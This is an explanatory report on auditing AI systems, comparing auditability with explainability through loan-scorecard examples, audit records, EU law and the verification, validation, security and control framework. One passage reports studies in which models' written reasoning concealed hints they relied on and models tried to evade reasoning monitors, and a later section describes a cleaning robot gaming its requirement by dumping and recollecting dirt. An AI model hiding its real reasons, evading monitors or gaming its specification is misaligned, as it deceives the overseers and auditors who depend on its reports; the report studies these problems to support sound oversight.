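# Auditability of AI systems and the four requirements of verification, validation, security and control

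## What is an audit of an AI system, and what is an explanation?

An audit of an AI system is an independent check of stated claims about the system against a standard, using evidence. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a particular output, or of how it produces outputs in general. People often ask for both, but they require different information. Suppose a bank's software refuses someone a loan. An auditor can test the bank's claim that the software treats men and women with the same finances alike by submitting matched applications and comparing the results. The applicant could not learn from that comparison why the software refused the loan.

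Auditability is the property of a system, its records and its operator that makes an audit possible. It matters most where software affects people's lives and even its makers struggle to explain it. An auditor's checks can be divided into verification, validity, security and control, which Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark named in 2015 as four areas of work on dependable AI.

### Why a model's parameters do not read as reasons

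A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from handwritten rules, together with the code and people around it. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, treats this as the main difference from conventional software. In a conventional program, someone writes a condition such as "refuse the loan if the applicant has missed three payments", and anyone can find that line later. To build a learned system, developers start with a mathematical function full of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over thousands or billions of examples. The finished function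 is the model. Nobody chose the individual numbers, so nobody can explain the purpose of each one the way a programmer can explain a line of code.

An invented scorecard makes the contrast plain. A lender computes

score = 2 × missed payments + new loans this year − years in current job

and refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. Each multiplier reads as a reason: a missed payment counts twice as much as a new loan. A neural network given the same three facts computes perhaps a few hundred such sums side by side, passes each through a function that bends it, and feeds the results into another layer of sums. There is no longer one multiplier for missed payments. Their effect runs through several hundred numbers and changes with the rest of the application, so that one more missed payment could raise the score of one applicant and lower that of another.

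Anyone who holds a system's parameters can redo its arithmetic, but no step in that arithmetic corresponds to a reason. *Towards Transparency by Design for Artificial Intelligence* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2020) concludes that even experts find the more advanced systems virtually impossible to trace step by step. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls this intrinsic opacity and distinguishes it from the opacity that arises when companies conceal details for commercial reasons, when lay readers lack technical training, and when organisations don't think to write down their decisions, as often happens. Better record-keeping can help a good deal with concealment and forgotten decisions, but it doesn't make the parameters readable.

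### Explanations of one output and of a whole model

An applicant with three missed payments, one new loan and two years in the current job scores 6 + 1 − 2 = 5, and the lender refuses the loan. An explanation of that one output is that the missed payments supplied six points, and that with one fewer the score would have been 3 and the lender would have approved the loan. An account of the whole model is the formula with its threshold, which covers every applicant. The first may be enough for the applicant, but only the formula shows that ten years in one job cancel out five missed payments, which a supervisor of the lender would want to know.

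The scorecard provides both kinds of account because people can read it directly. For a neural network, people usually have to construct an explanation after the fact. One common method is to vary the application slightly many times, record how the output changes, and fit a small, readable formula to the results for cases close to that applicant's. The resulting explanation, perhaps "missed payments mattered most here", describes the formula, and it describes the network only as far as the formula fits it. With a chatbot, users often just ask why it gave an answer. The reply is another output of the same model, and it may not match what led to the first.

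A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output, not just a plausible reason for it. If a model can be read directly, its formula is a faithful explanation, but an explanation produced after the fact has to be tested for faithfulness. Lenders and others still choose unreadable models because systems that predict more accurately tend to be harder to interpret, a trade-off that Felzmann and colleagues describe. The size of the trade-off depends on the task. A scorecard may do nearly as well as a neural network on a short table of financial facts, but it would do very poorly at recognising faces.

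### The parts of an audit

An audit has a claim, a standard, evidence, an independent auditor, a finding and, if the finding is bad, a remedy. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows how these fit together in a teaching case with constructed records. A firm uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions by itself, to summarise documents and email them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as it stands because it doesn't specify which emails count, what period it covers, or what approving involves.

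Zhao's rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026. The standard is a numbered version of the firm's own policy, which requires a signed-in person to approve, before sending, a permission that names the recipient and the exact attachment. The evidence is three logs, written separately by the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway through which every external message passes. The auditor and the firm also agree in advance what would count for and against the claim. Because the claim covers only emails with attachments, it is narrower than the firm's original sentence, so a good result would still leave part of the public promise unchecked.

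On 6 March the agent emailed a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat window and the gateway's log contains the delivery, but the permission server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no matching permission. This one email is enough to contradict the claim. Another email also has no permission on record, but the firm had lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao calls this case undecidable and asks the auditor to name the missing record, since a permission may have existed even though the files don't contain it. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every March delivery to a valid permission. The firm could address these gaps by having the gateway check for a permission before each delivery and by putting an identifier on every entry so that the logs can be matched. Even then, the logs would not show whether the person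 who clicked "confirm" understood what they were agreeing to.

AI audits most often fall short on independence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes aircraft certification as its model. Certification requires external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the requirement, so a claim about a whole system needs a test of the whole system. The paper reports that independent oversight is often absent from what people call AI audits. It also cites a count in which over 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% target the full system. As a warning, it gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and the pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.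 Testing one component could not have shown whether the aircraft and its crew would cope together.

An organisation's own staff carry out internal audits, and outsiders carry out external ones. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) credits internal audits with catching problems while developers can still fix them, but notes that organisations rarely publish the results and that outsiders don't find them credible. External auditors include accredited assessment bodies, audit firms, researchers, campaign groups and journalists. For example, Verma and colleagues count ProPublica's work on COMPAS as an audit. It found that the tool, which US courts use to predict reoffending, was biased against defendants of colour. If external auditors start only after release, however, the system may already have been causing harm for some time. They also may not be independent if the company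 under audit pays them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore calls for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, and for auditors to define their own criteria instead of confirming tests the company picked.

### Auditability and the words around it

Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, whether or not the system is transparent or explainable. The definition covers the processes for developing, testing, deploying and maintaining the system. A network that nobody can interpret may therefore be auditable if its operator keeps what an audit requires. Even a scorecard that anyone can read is not auditable if the bank can't determine which version it was using in March.

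Auditability is independent of explainability by definition, but the two are less separate in practice. The same paper calls transparency and explainability critical contributors to an effective audit, and it lists the opacity of large models among the barriers auditors face. It is therefore debatable whether auditability is a weaker demand than explainability.

Transparency, in their usage, is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. Felzmann and colleagues add that it is a relation between whoever discloses information and whoever receives it, so sending a refused applicant a file of parameters provides very little transparency, even though it discloses a great deal. Explainability is the property that lets people understand why a system produces its outputs. Traceability is narrower and more practical. *Audit Trails for Accountability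 in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which versions, settings and decisions lay behind a system's behaviour at a given time.

Cobbe and colleagues took the idea of reviewability from English administrative law, where judges reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether the process was lawful, not whether the outcome was right. They check, for example, whether the official weighed the relevant facts and left out the irrelevant ones. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. In software, a process is reviewable if people keep suitable records at every stage, from the first decision to commission a system, through building and use, to later investigation. Reviewability is wider than auditability in that a court, a regulator or the organisation's own management may read the records, and they may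 review a single decision. It is also looser, because it needs no independent auditor and no standard fixed beforehand. Verma and colleagues treat the two as one concept, which is reasonable because both depend on the records.

### What an auditable system keeps on record

The Fraunhofer catalogue, Ojewale and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues come at record-keeping from engineering, computer science and law, and their lists overlap a good deal. Put together, they ask an operator to keep:

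- the training and test data, with their source, date and revision number, and a note of which data went into which version of the model;
- every version of the model, meaning its saved parameters, the settings of the training run and the exact versions of the software libraries it depends on;
- test results, with what the testers covered and which limitations they knew about when they signed off;
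- logs of the system in use, with inputs, outputs, times and the settings then in force, plus the random seeds (the starting values for any element of chance) where someone may need to reproduce an output;
- a history of changes after release, with the reason for each;
- the human decisions: why the organisation wanted the system, what its impact assessment found, who approved each release, and who waived a safeguard and on what grounds.

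Engineers already tend to keep the technical items for their own use, but Ojewale and colleagues find that the approvals go missing, either scattered across email threads or never written down.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate logging invades privacy and can bury the useful records, and the Fraunhofer catalogue notes that logging can conflict with data protection and security. Records are useful when they help an auditor answer a question. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five questions that an auditor must be able to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They also prove that if the records omit even one field that a rule depends on, nobody can decide whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, if a log lists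 every database query but not what the agent asked for, an auditor can't use it to check a rule about what the agent may ask for.

Auditors seldom see all of this, and their access is usually divided into three levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. White-box access covers the system's internals, including its parameters. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data and staff. A regulator may have extensive outside-the-box access without any access to the model itself.

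The inquiry into a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how much investigators can learn from a system's records. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The inquiry used the same sort of evidence as an audit, but its aim was to find a cause rather than to test a claim. An Uber test car was driving itself at 45 miles an hour when a woman began to cross the road, pushing a bicycle. The car's data showed that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her from then on, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator in the driver's seat. A cabin camera had filmed the operator looking down towards her phone until about a second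 before the crash. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors.

The records also partly explain why the software did not recognise the pedestrian. According to the investigators' report, as quoted in WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Investigators could establish this human omission without reading the model's parameters. The sequence of wrong labels shows what the software concluded at each moment, but not how the sensor readings led to that conclusion rather than another. This is the limit Ojewale and colleagues have in mind when they write that audit trails give traceability "but not causal explanation". The log of one drive also cannot show whether the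 same software would have recognised the next person to cross with a bicycle, which someone could only find out by running tests or understanding the model.

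## Is auditability weaker than explainability?

Auditability requires less insight into how a system works than explainability does, but it is not logically weaker. It would be logically weaker only if every explainable system were also auditable, and some explainable systems are not.

The invented lender's scorecard refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. Suppose the lender starts refusing people at 4 in the middle of March and keeps no record of the date. One applicant with a score of 4 gets a loan that month and another with the same score does not. Anyone can read both versions of the rule and explain what each does, but an auditor can't tell whether the lender followed its own policy, because nobody knows which threshold applied to which application.

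### Claims about behaviour and claims about reasons

How much an auditor has to understand about a system depends on the claim. An auditor can use matched applications to test a claim about behaviour, such as "We treat men and women with the same finances alike." To check a claim about a reason, such as "We refused you because of your missed payments", the auditor needs a faithful explanation or a substitute for one.

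Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) make a similar distinction mathematically in *XAudit*, a study of auditing with explanations. They call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input must have the property to the same degree. Whether an applicant's postcode affects the decision is testable, since an auditor can look for two applications that differ only in postcode and get different answers. Whether the software reads the postcode is not testable, because a program that adds the postcode to the score and then subtracts it can give the same answers as one that never reads it, and an auditor would have to look inside the programs to tell them apart.

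So auditability is a weaker requirement than explainability for claims about a system's behaviour. To check claims about its reasons or inner workings, an auditor needs much the same understanding that explainability would provide, as well as the records.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI treated auditability as a fallback in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group wanted decisions to be explainable as far as possible, because people can't properly contest a decision they know nothing about. But it acknowledged that it isn't always possible to explain why a model produced an output. In those cases, it said, operators may instead need "traceability, auditability and transparent communication on system capabilities", provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The need for these measures depends on the context and on how much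 harm a wrong output could do.

The fallback makes sense for claims about behaviour. It is less useful to someone who wants to know whether the lender's stated reason is the real one, because traceability can't confirm this. The same guidelines list auditability under accountability, where it is not a substitute for explainability. There the group wanted independent auditors to be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights, and did not exempt systems that people can explain.

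### Can an auditor rely on an explanation?

An operator's explanation of a decision is another claim for the auditor to check. For an opaque model, the explanation is usually a simple formula fitted to cases similar to the applicant's. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object that such explanations are not unique, because the next applicant may get a different formula for the same model. They add that the explanations are not sincere, because the formula did not produce the decision. A refused applicant who makes changes based on the formula may therefore be refused again.

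*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies mathematically whether outsiders could catch a bad explanation. It treats an explanation as a region of cases around the applicant and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region, such as "among people with three or more missed payments and under five years in the job, the model refuses everyone". To check it, the auditor finds other applicants in the region and counts how often the rule and the model disagree. In this setting, the auditor receives a random sample of cases with their decisions and explanations, and can't choose which cases to ask about. From that sample, they must estimate what share of the explanations have rules that disagree with the model more often than some tolerance γ.

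The difficulty lies in finding other cases in the region. Let λ be the share of the whole population that falls inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs a number of cases that grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer, whatever method the auditor uses, there is some model and some set of explanations that it will misjudge at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with about

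1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

cases, leaving out logarithmic factors, where ε₁ and ε₂ set how precise the estimate must be. Large regions therefore make auditing feasible and tiny ones make it hopeless.

The size of the regions depends on the data. In the paper's example, the cases lie on three concentric spheres and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. Any straight-line explanation of a case on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or cover no more than 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of input variables. With only 20 variables, that is less than one case in a billion, so an auditor would have to collect billions of decisions to expect even a few cases in the same region.

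This is a constructed example, and the lower bound concerns the worst case. The framework doesn't cover SHAP, a widely used method, because SHAP doesn't define a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also accept that explanations of decisions about short tables of facts can be auditable, which may include a loan form with ten boxes but not a medical scan. Passing their check is only a minimum, since an explanation can match the model closely in its region and still mislead in some other way. For high-dimensional data, they conclude that customers could never verify the explanations, even by pooling their decisions and explanations, and that someone with more access to the model would have to do it.

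Yadav and colleagues' finding that a single explanation can settle an audit seems to contradict this, but they assume much more. Their auditor chooses the questions and knows what type of model produces the answers, and the company holding the model replies truthfully. The auditor checks whether one particular fact about applicants can change the decision. One question is enough if the model is linear (a weighted sum with a threshold) and the company answers each question with a counterfactual explanation, which is the nearest possible case that would get a different decision.

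For example, on the lender's scorecard, an applicant with four missed payments, one new loan and two years in the job scores 8 + 1 − 2 = 7. The decision flips just past 3.33 missed payments, 0.67 new loans and 2.33 years in the job, where the score reaches 5. The changes are −0.67, −0.33 and +0.33, which are the multipliers 2, 1 and −1 divided by 3 with their signs reversed. The auditor learns from this one answer that all three facts count, and how much each counts relative to the others. If the form also asked for the applicant's age and the formula ignored it, the age would come back unchanged.

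However, this result depends on allowing fractions such as 3.33 missed payments, which nobody can have. In whole numbers, one of the two nearest approvable cases has three missed payments, no new loans and the same two years in the job, which scores 4. An auditor who applied the shortcut to that case would wrongly conclude that years in the job make no difference.

Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. An anchor describes a group of similar cases that all get the same answer. A company can truthfully pick a group from which the auditor learns nothing new, so in the worst case anchors don't reduce the number of questions the auditor needs, although ordinary anchors cut it by more than half on a standard income dataset. For decision trees, which sort cases through a branching series of checks, the explanation is the path the case took. On credit-default data, with a tree of 1,030 nodes,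 auditors who saw the paths needed 54 questions on average to discover whether a customer's sex affected the prediction, compared with 905 with random testing.

All of this depends on the company being honest. Yadav and colleagues say the auditor can't tell if the company answers every question from a different model, and that the remedy is for the company to give the real model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can test them, but by the paper's formula, checking an anchor's stated precision to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples. An auditor who ignores the explanations and tests random pairs of applications that differ only in sex needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of exposing a model that treats one such pair in a hundred differently. Yadav and colleagues therefore advise an auditor who expects lies to skip the anchors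 and test behaviour directly. Since audits matter most when outsiders don't trust the operator, this is a strong reason not to build an audit on the operator's own explanations.

Another kind of explanation is the reasoning that many chatbots and AI agents write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used no hints, but asked models both whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than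 X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each. The rate ranged from 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. By contrast, in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models tasks too hard to do without writing out the steps. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor reading their reasoning, unless the researchers gave them substantial help. Written reasoning therefore seems most informative when the model needs it to do the task. It deserves least trust when the model could have reached the answer without it, as with a loan decision it could make in one step. An auditor who finds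 an improper reason in the text has learned something, but finding none doesn't show that there was none.

Researchers can also look for explanations inside the model. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, sees some promise in techniques pioneered at Anthropic, which try to isolate the parts of a neural network that cause a particular kind of output. Changing those parts changes the output, but not always as the researchers intended, because so many parts of the network interact. An auditor could reasonably use such findings as leads, but would have to confirm them with other evidence.

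### Readable models, tested results or a documented design

One response to unreliable explanations is to use models that don't need them. Babic and Cohen cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that designers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful facts. For example, a model with three rules matched the accuracy of COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin also argues that when many models perform equally well on a task, at least one of them is probably readable, even if nobody has found it yet.

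Dziugaite and colleagues object that readable models are a subset of all models, so the best readable one may be worse than the best overall. That is true, but it doesn't show how big the gap is for any particular task, and the gap could be zero. Babic and Cohen take a middle position, presuming in favour of a readable model and requiring anyone who wants an opaque one to produce evidence that it suits the task better. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy to make the reasons visible. The presumption looks sound for loans and benefits, where the data are mostly tables, and a readable model would give an auditor a rule to compare with the written policy.

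Where no readable model performs well enough, the obvious alternative is to test the results. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) want regulators to make validation central, which means ensuring that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They classify systems by validity and explainability. They would accept deep learning systems that perform well, which are valid but opaque, in medicine or finance after testing, but would limit systems that are explainable but not fully tested to exploration and trials. The paper also calls for independent bodies to evaluate high-risk systems before and after release. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel concede that when a valid but opaque system goes wrong, the source of the error is hard to find, so they would still require developers to invest in explanations where the expense is reasonable.

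Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the premise that such systems are incomprehensible. People build software for a purpose, and somebody decides that it is good enough for that purpose. Outsiders can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers rejected, and what evidence persuaded them that the system was adequate. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll's example is a credit model that learns to associate good clothes with creditworthiness. Reviewers can reject it without tracing its arithmetic, because a competent review would notice that good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. When a system is beyond review, Kroll blames choices by the people in charge. For instance, engineers can make any computer system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, and Kroll calls it malpractice not to do so where it matters.

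Kroll's account of understanding is close to what this report calls auditability, and it is a good argument that opacity shouldn't excuse an operator from scrutiny. It fits best where a system has a definite purpose. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot can't set out requirements for everything their customers will do with it. But an office that adopts the chatbot for a particular job does make the kind of decision Kroll has in mind, and an auditor can ask it to defend that decision.

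However, testing the model alone is not enough. Buijsman collects experiments in which accurate but opaque systems did not improve people's decisions, or made them worse. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when they disagreed with the system. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

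Buijsman takes this as a reason to want explanations even if only results matter, but the evidence for that step is weaker. In most of the studies Buijsman reviews, showing people which inputs the system weighted most did little or nothing for their decisions. Buijsman replies that those explanations didn't improve people's understanding of the system either, so they were a poor test of what understanding would do. A few studies with explanations designed for the particular task did reduce overreliance. Buijsman also grants that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, the argument from results gives no reason to reject it. And an auditor could have caught the failure in both experiments without any explanation, by comparing people's final decisions with and without the software. The experiments are strong evidence against auditing a model apart from its users, but they don't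 show that audits need explainability.

Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the decision rather than of the model, and keeping the two apart. One health insurer uses software to screen claims and automatically pays those that score high enough. An employee assesses every other claim without seeing any AI output, and can give reasons for a refusal. Those reasons don't explain why the software sent some people's claims for scrutiny and not others', which matters if scrutiny means weeks of delay and the software picks certain groups more often.

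### What a refused applicant is owed

Auditors ask mainly about all of a system's decisions together, while an applicant asks about one. According to McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, a regulator deciding whether to approve a system mostly needs an explanation of the whole model in advance, while someone challenging a decision needs an explanation of that decision afterwards. They add that technical explanation methods don't supply good reasons for a decision. Such a method may show that a model gives a certain fact a large weight, but only the people who trained the model can answer for letting it do so.

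Buijsman sets out the philosophical case for a right to explanation. Kate Vredenburgh bases it on informed self-advocacy, which requires people to know how a decision works so that they can plan to get a better result and hold someone to account for mistakes. Vaassen argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals. Seth Lazar argues that those who hold power over others through AI systems owe them explanations if that power is to be legitimate. None of these arguments depends on explanations improving the system's decisions. A lender could wrong the people it refuses by leaving them no way to respond, even if every refusal was correct.

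One reply is that explanations matter less than accuracy. The bioethicist Alex John London points out that doctors have long used treatments that work for reasons nobody understands, and that preferring an explainable diagnostic system to a more accurate one would leave some patients undiagnosed. This is persuasive in medicine, where doctor and patient want the same outcome. A lender and an applicant often want different outcomes, and the applicant may need to contest a refusal. Knowing that the system is 95% accurate doesn't help, because the applicant still can't tell whether this refusal is one of the mistakes.

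Another reply, from Maya Krishnan, is that checking for discrimination requires only the distribution of outcomes. The distribution is enough to find a disparity. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule of thumb used by American regulators, under which a hiring rate for one group below 80% of another's indicates discrimination. If an employer hires 50% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the women's rate is only 40% of the men's. But an American claimant must also identify which of the employer's practices caused the disparity, which EU law does not require. If the employer uses a model that combines hundreds of inputs, the claimant may well need some explanation of how the model works.

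Kroll objects to the right to explanation itself, because an explanation given to one person does not show how the system treats groups, often fails to clarify the decision about that person, and does not change the balance of power. The point about groups is correct, but it shows only that a right to explanation is not enough and that someone should audit the system as well.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that people are owed a justification instead. A motivating reason is what actually led to a decision, while a normative reason is what makes the decision a good one. They argue that normative reasons matter most to the person affected, and they apply this to hiring, social care and loans. They compare this to a court of appeal, which examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to find out what the judge was thinking. They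 also imagine an organ-allocation system that is simple enough for everyone to understand, but that nobody should accept because it marks patients down for driving a red sports car.

Babic and Cohen argued almost the reverse in 2023. They imagined a racist judge who tells every Black defendant that the sentence is harsher because of a lack of remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason, and the justification would hold up in any single case. But the judge never uses it against white defendants, which only a comparison across cases reveals. Babic and Cohen concluded that the law tolerates such insincerity in judges because nobody can inspect a judge's motives, but shouldn't tolerate it in software, where a readable model can supply the real reasons.

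The two positions are compatible up to a point, since the later paper still prefers readable models for critical decisions and turns to justification mainly where such models aren't available. But the example of the judge remains a problem for it. A lender with an opaque model could write a respectable justification for each refusal while the model did something the lender would never defend. Babic and colleagues partly answer this by asking for scrutiny of outcomes across groups and over time, including whether a decision-maker has quietly switched from one rationale to another. That scrutiny is an audit, and a justification for one decision is worth much more if someone independent has checked that the lender applies the same reason to everybody.

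European law now requires explanations in some of these cases, although Kirat and colleagues warn that the idea has several meanings in the legal texts. Article 86 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. A person may ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require an account of the model's inner workings, and is closer to Buijsman's proposal that someone must be able to explain the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions,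 and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already goes further in one respect. It entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit too weak. The court held that the company must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which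 then weighs the interests on both sides.

The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. The court also suggested that the explanation could tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which is easier to test than other kinds because it is a claim about the model's behaviour. If a lender says "with one fewer missed payment we would have approved you", an auditor can change that one figure, run the application again and see whether it is approved. It is much harder to establish that no smaller change would have been enough, as Yadav and colleagues point out, but the applicant can at least find out whether the advice is true. The auditor has to test the version of the model that refused the applicant, with the settings and data of that day, so nobody can check the explanation unless the lender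 has kept them.

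## What are verification, validation, security and control?

An auditor who has the right version of a model and its records still has to decide what to check. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) names four areas that can serve as a checklist: verification, validation, security and control. The article is about research that scientists should do, not about audits, but each area corresponds to a different way in which an AI system may fail to do what people want, and an auditor has to look for the same failures.

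- Verification is about proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity is about making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements doesn't also behave in unwanted ways. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security is about preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties.
- Control is about keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

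Russell and colleagues define verification in terms of proof, but they also include any method that gives high confidence. An auditor of a learned system can seldom get a proof and usually has to rely on tests, so it is more useful to treat verification as checking, by any means, that a system meets its specification. The specification is the written statement of what the system must and must not do, and under which conditions.

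The article has no guiding question for security, but *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion document from the Future of Life Institute, gives one: "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" This question is narrower than the definition. For example, a loan applicant who works out which false answers lead to approval has manipulated the lender's software without gaining access to it.

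### The older engineering pair

The questions for verification and validity come from software engineering. The software engineer Barry Boehm used almost the same words in 1984, with "product" in place of "system". The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s, traces "verification" to the Latin *veritas*, truth, and "validation" to *valere*, to be worth. Engineers verify software by showing that it matches its specification, and validate it by showing that it meets its operational goals. Pezze and Young write in a textbook on software testing that verification compares specifications, designs and code with one another, while validation compares them with what people actually need. An engineer can therefore do much of the verification at a desk, but has to find out about the world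 to validate anything. In NASA's software handbook, validation includes the operating environment, under both normal and abnormal conditions.

The National Academies found that practitioners no longer tried to separate the two activities and just spoke of "V&V". That may do little harm when one team can fix either kind of mistake before launch, but the distinction helps an auditor see who should answer for a failure. The builders need to explain why a system doesn't meet its specification, but if it meets a bad specification, the explanation should come from the people who wrote or accepted it.

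Developers do verification and validation as part of their ordinary work, so neither is an audit by itself. The National Academies describe three ways a checking team can be independent. Technical independence means its members took no part in the development and use their own tools, or at least test the tools they share with the developers. Managerial independence means the team decides what to examine and how. Financial independence means someone outside the project controls the team's budget. The outside contractors who checked the Shuttle's software reported to NASA at the same level as the companies that wrote it, so they were only partly independent. A checking team inside the developer's company is especially likely to miss things the developers left out, because it shares their habits and culture.

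In *Life 3.0*, a book for general readers, Tegmark (2017) replaced "validity" with the engineers' word "validation" and defined the four terms more plainly. Verification ensures that software satisfies all the expected requirements, and validation checks whether people chose the right specification. Control is a human operator's ability to monitor the system and change its behaviour if necessary. Security deals with deliberate harm, while the other three deal with mistakes.

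Two of Tegmark's examples show how verification and validation differ. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in the late 1990s because two parts of its software used different units for force, which a check against a common specification could have exposed. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, some well-known American shares swung in price between a penny and $100,000. Tegmark blames this on assumptions in the trading programs that had stopped being true, rather than on a bug. One assumption was that a share was really worth one cent if the exchange's computer reported that price.

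### What a verification claim leaves open

Russell and colleagues write a verification result in the form "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Here φ (phi) is what the engineers assume about the system's surroundings, and ψ (psi) is what they require the system to do. The claim can be true and the system can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may be the wrong requirement.

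Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example taken from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. The robot's task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own dirt container. If there are 100 grams of dirt in the room, the robot collects 100 grams by cleaning the floor once. If it then dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, its total is 200, and every further round adds another 100. The robot that best meets the requirement will therefore dump and collect the same dirt until its battery runs out. An engineer could correctly prove that it collects more than any rival design. Russell and colleagues say that the requirement should have been about the cleanliness of the floor. If ψ is "at most one gram of dirt remains on the floor when the robot stops", the robot gains nothing by dumping.

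Even with the better requirement, things can go wrong if φ is false. Suppose the engineers assumed that the robot's sensor detects all dirt. On a carpet that hides pale dust, the robot stops with 20 grams still on the floor and violates ψ. Or suppose they assumed that every small object on the floor is dirt. When someone drops an earring, the robot sucks it up. The floor is clean, so the robot has satisfied ψ, but the false assumption led it to do something its owner didn't want. Russell and colleagues also allow for this case. So when a system meets its requirement and still does harm, an auditor should check whether the assumptions held before blaming the requirement.

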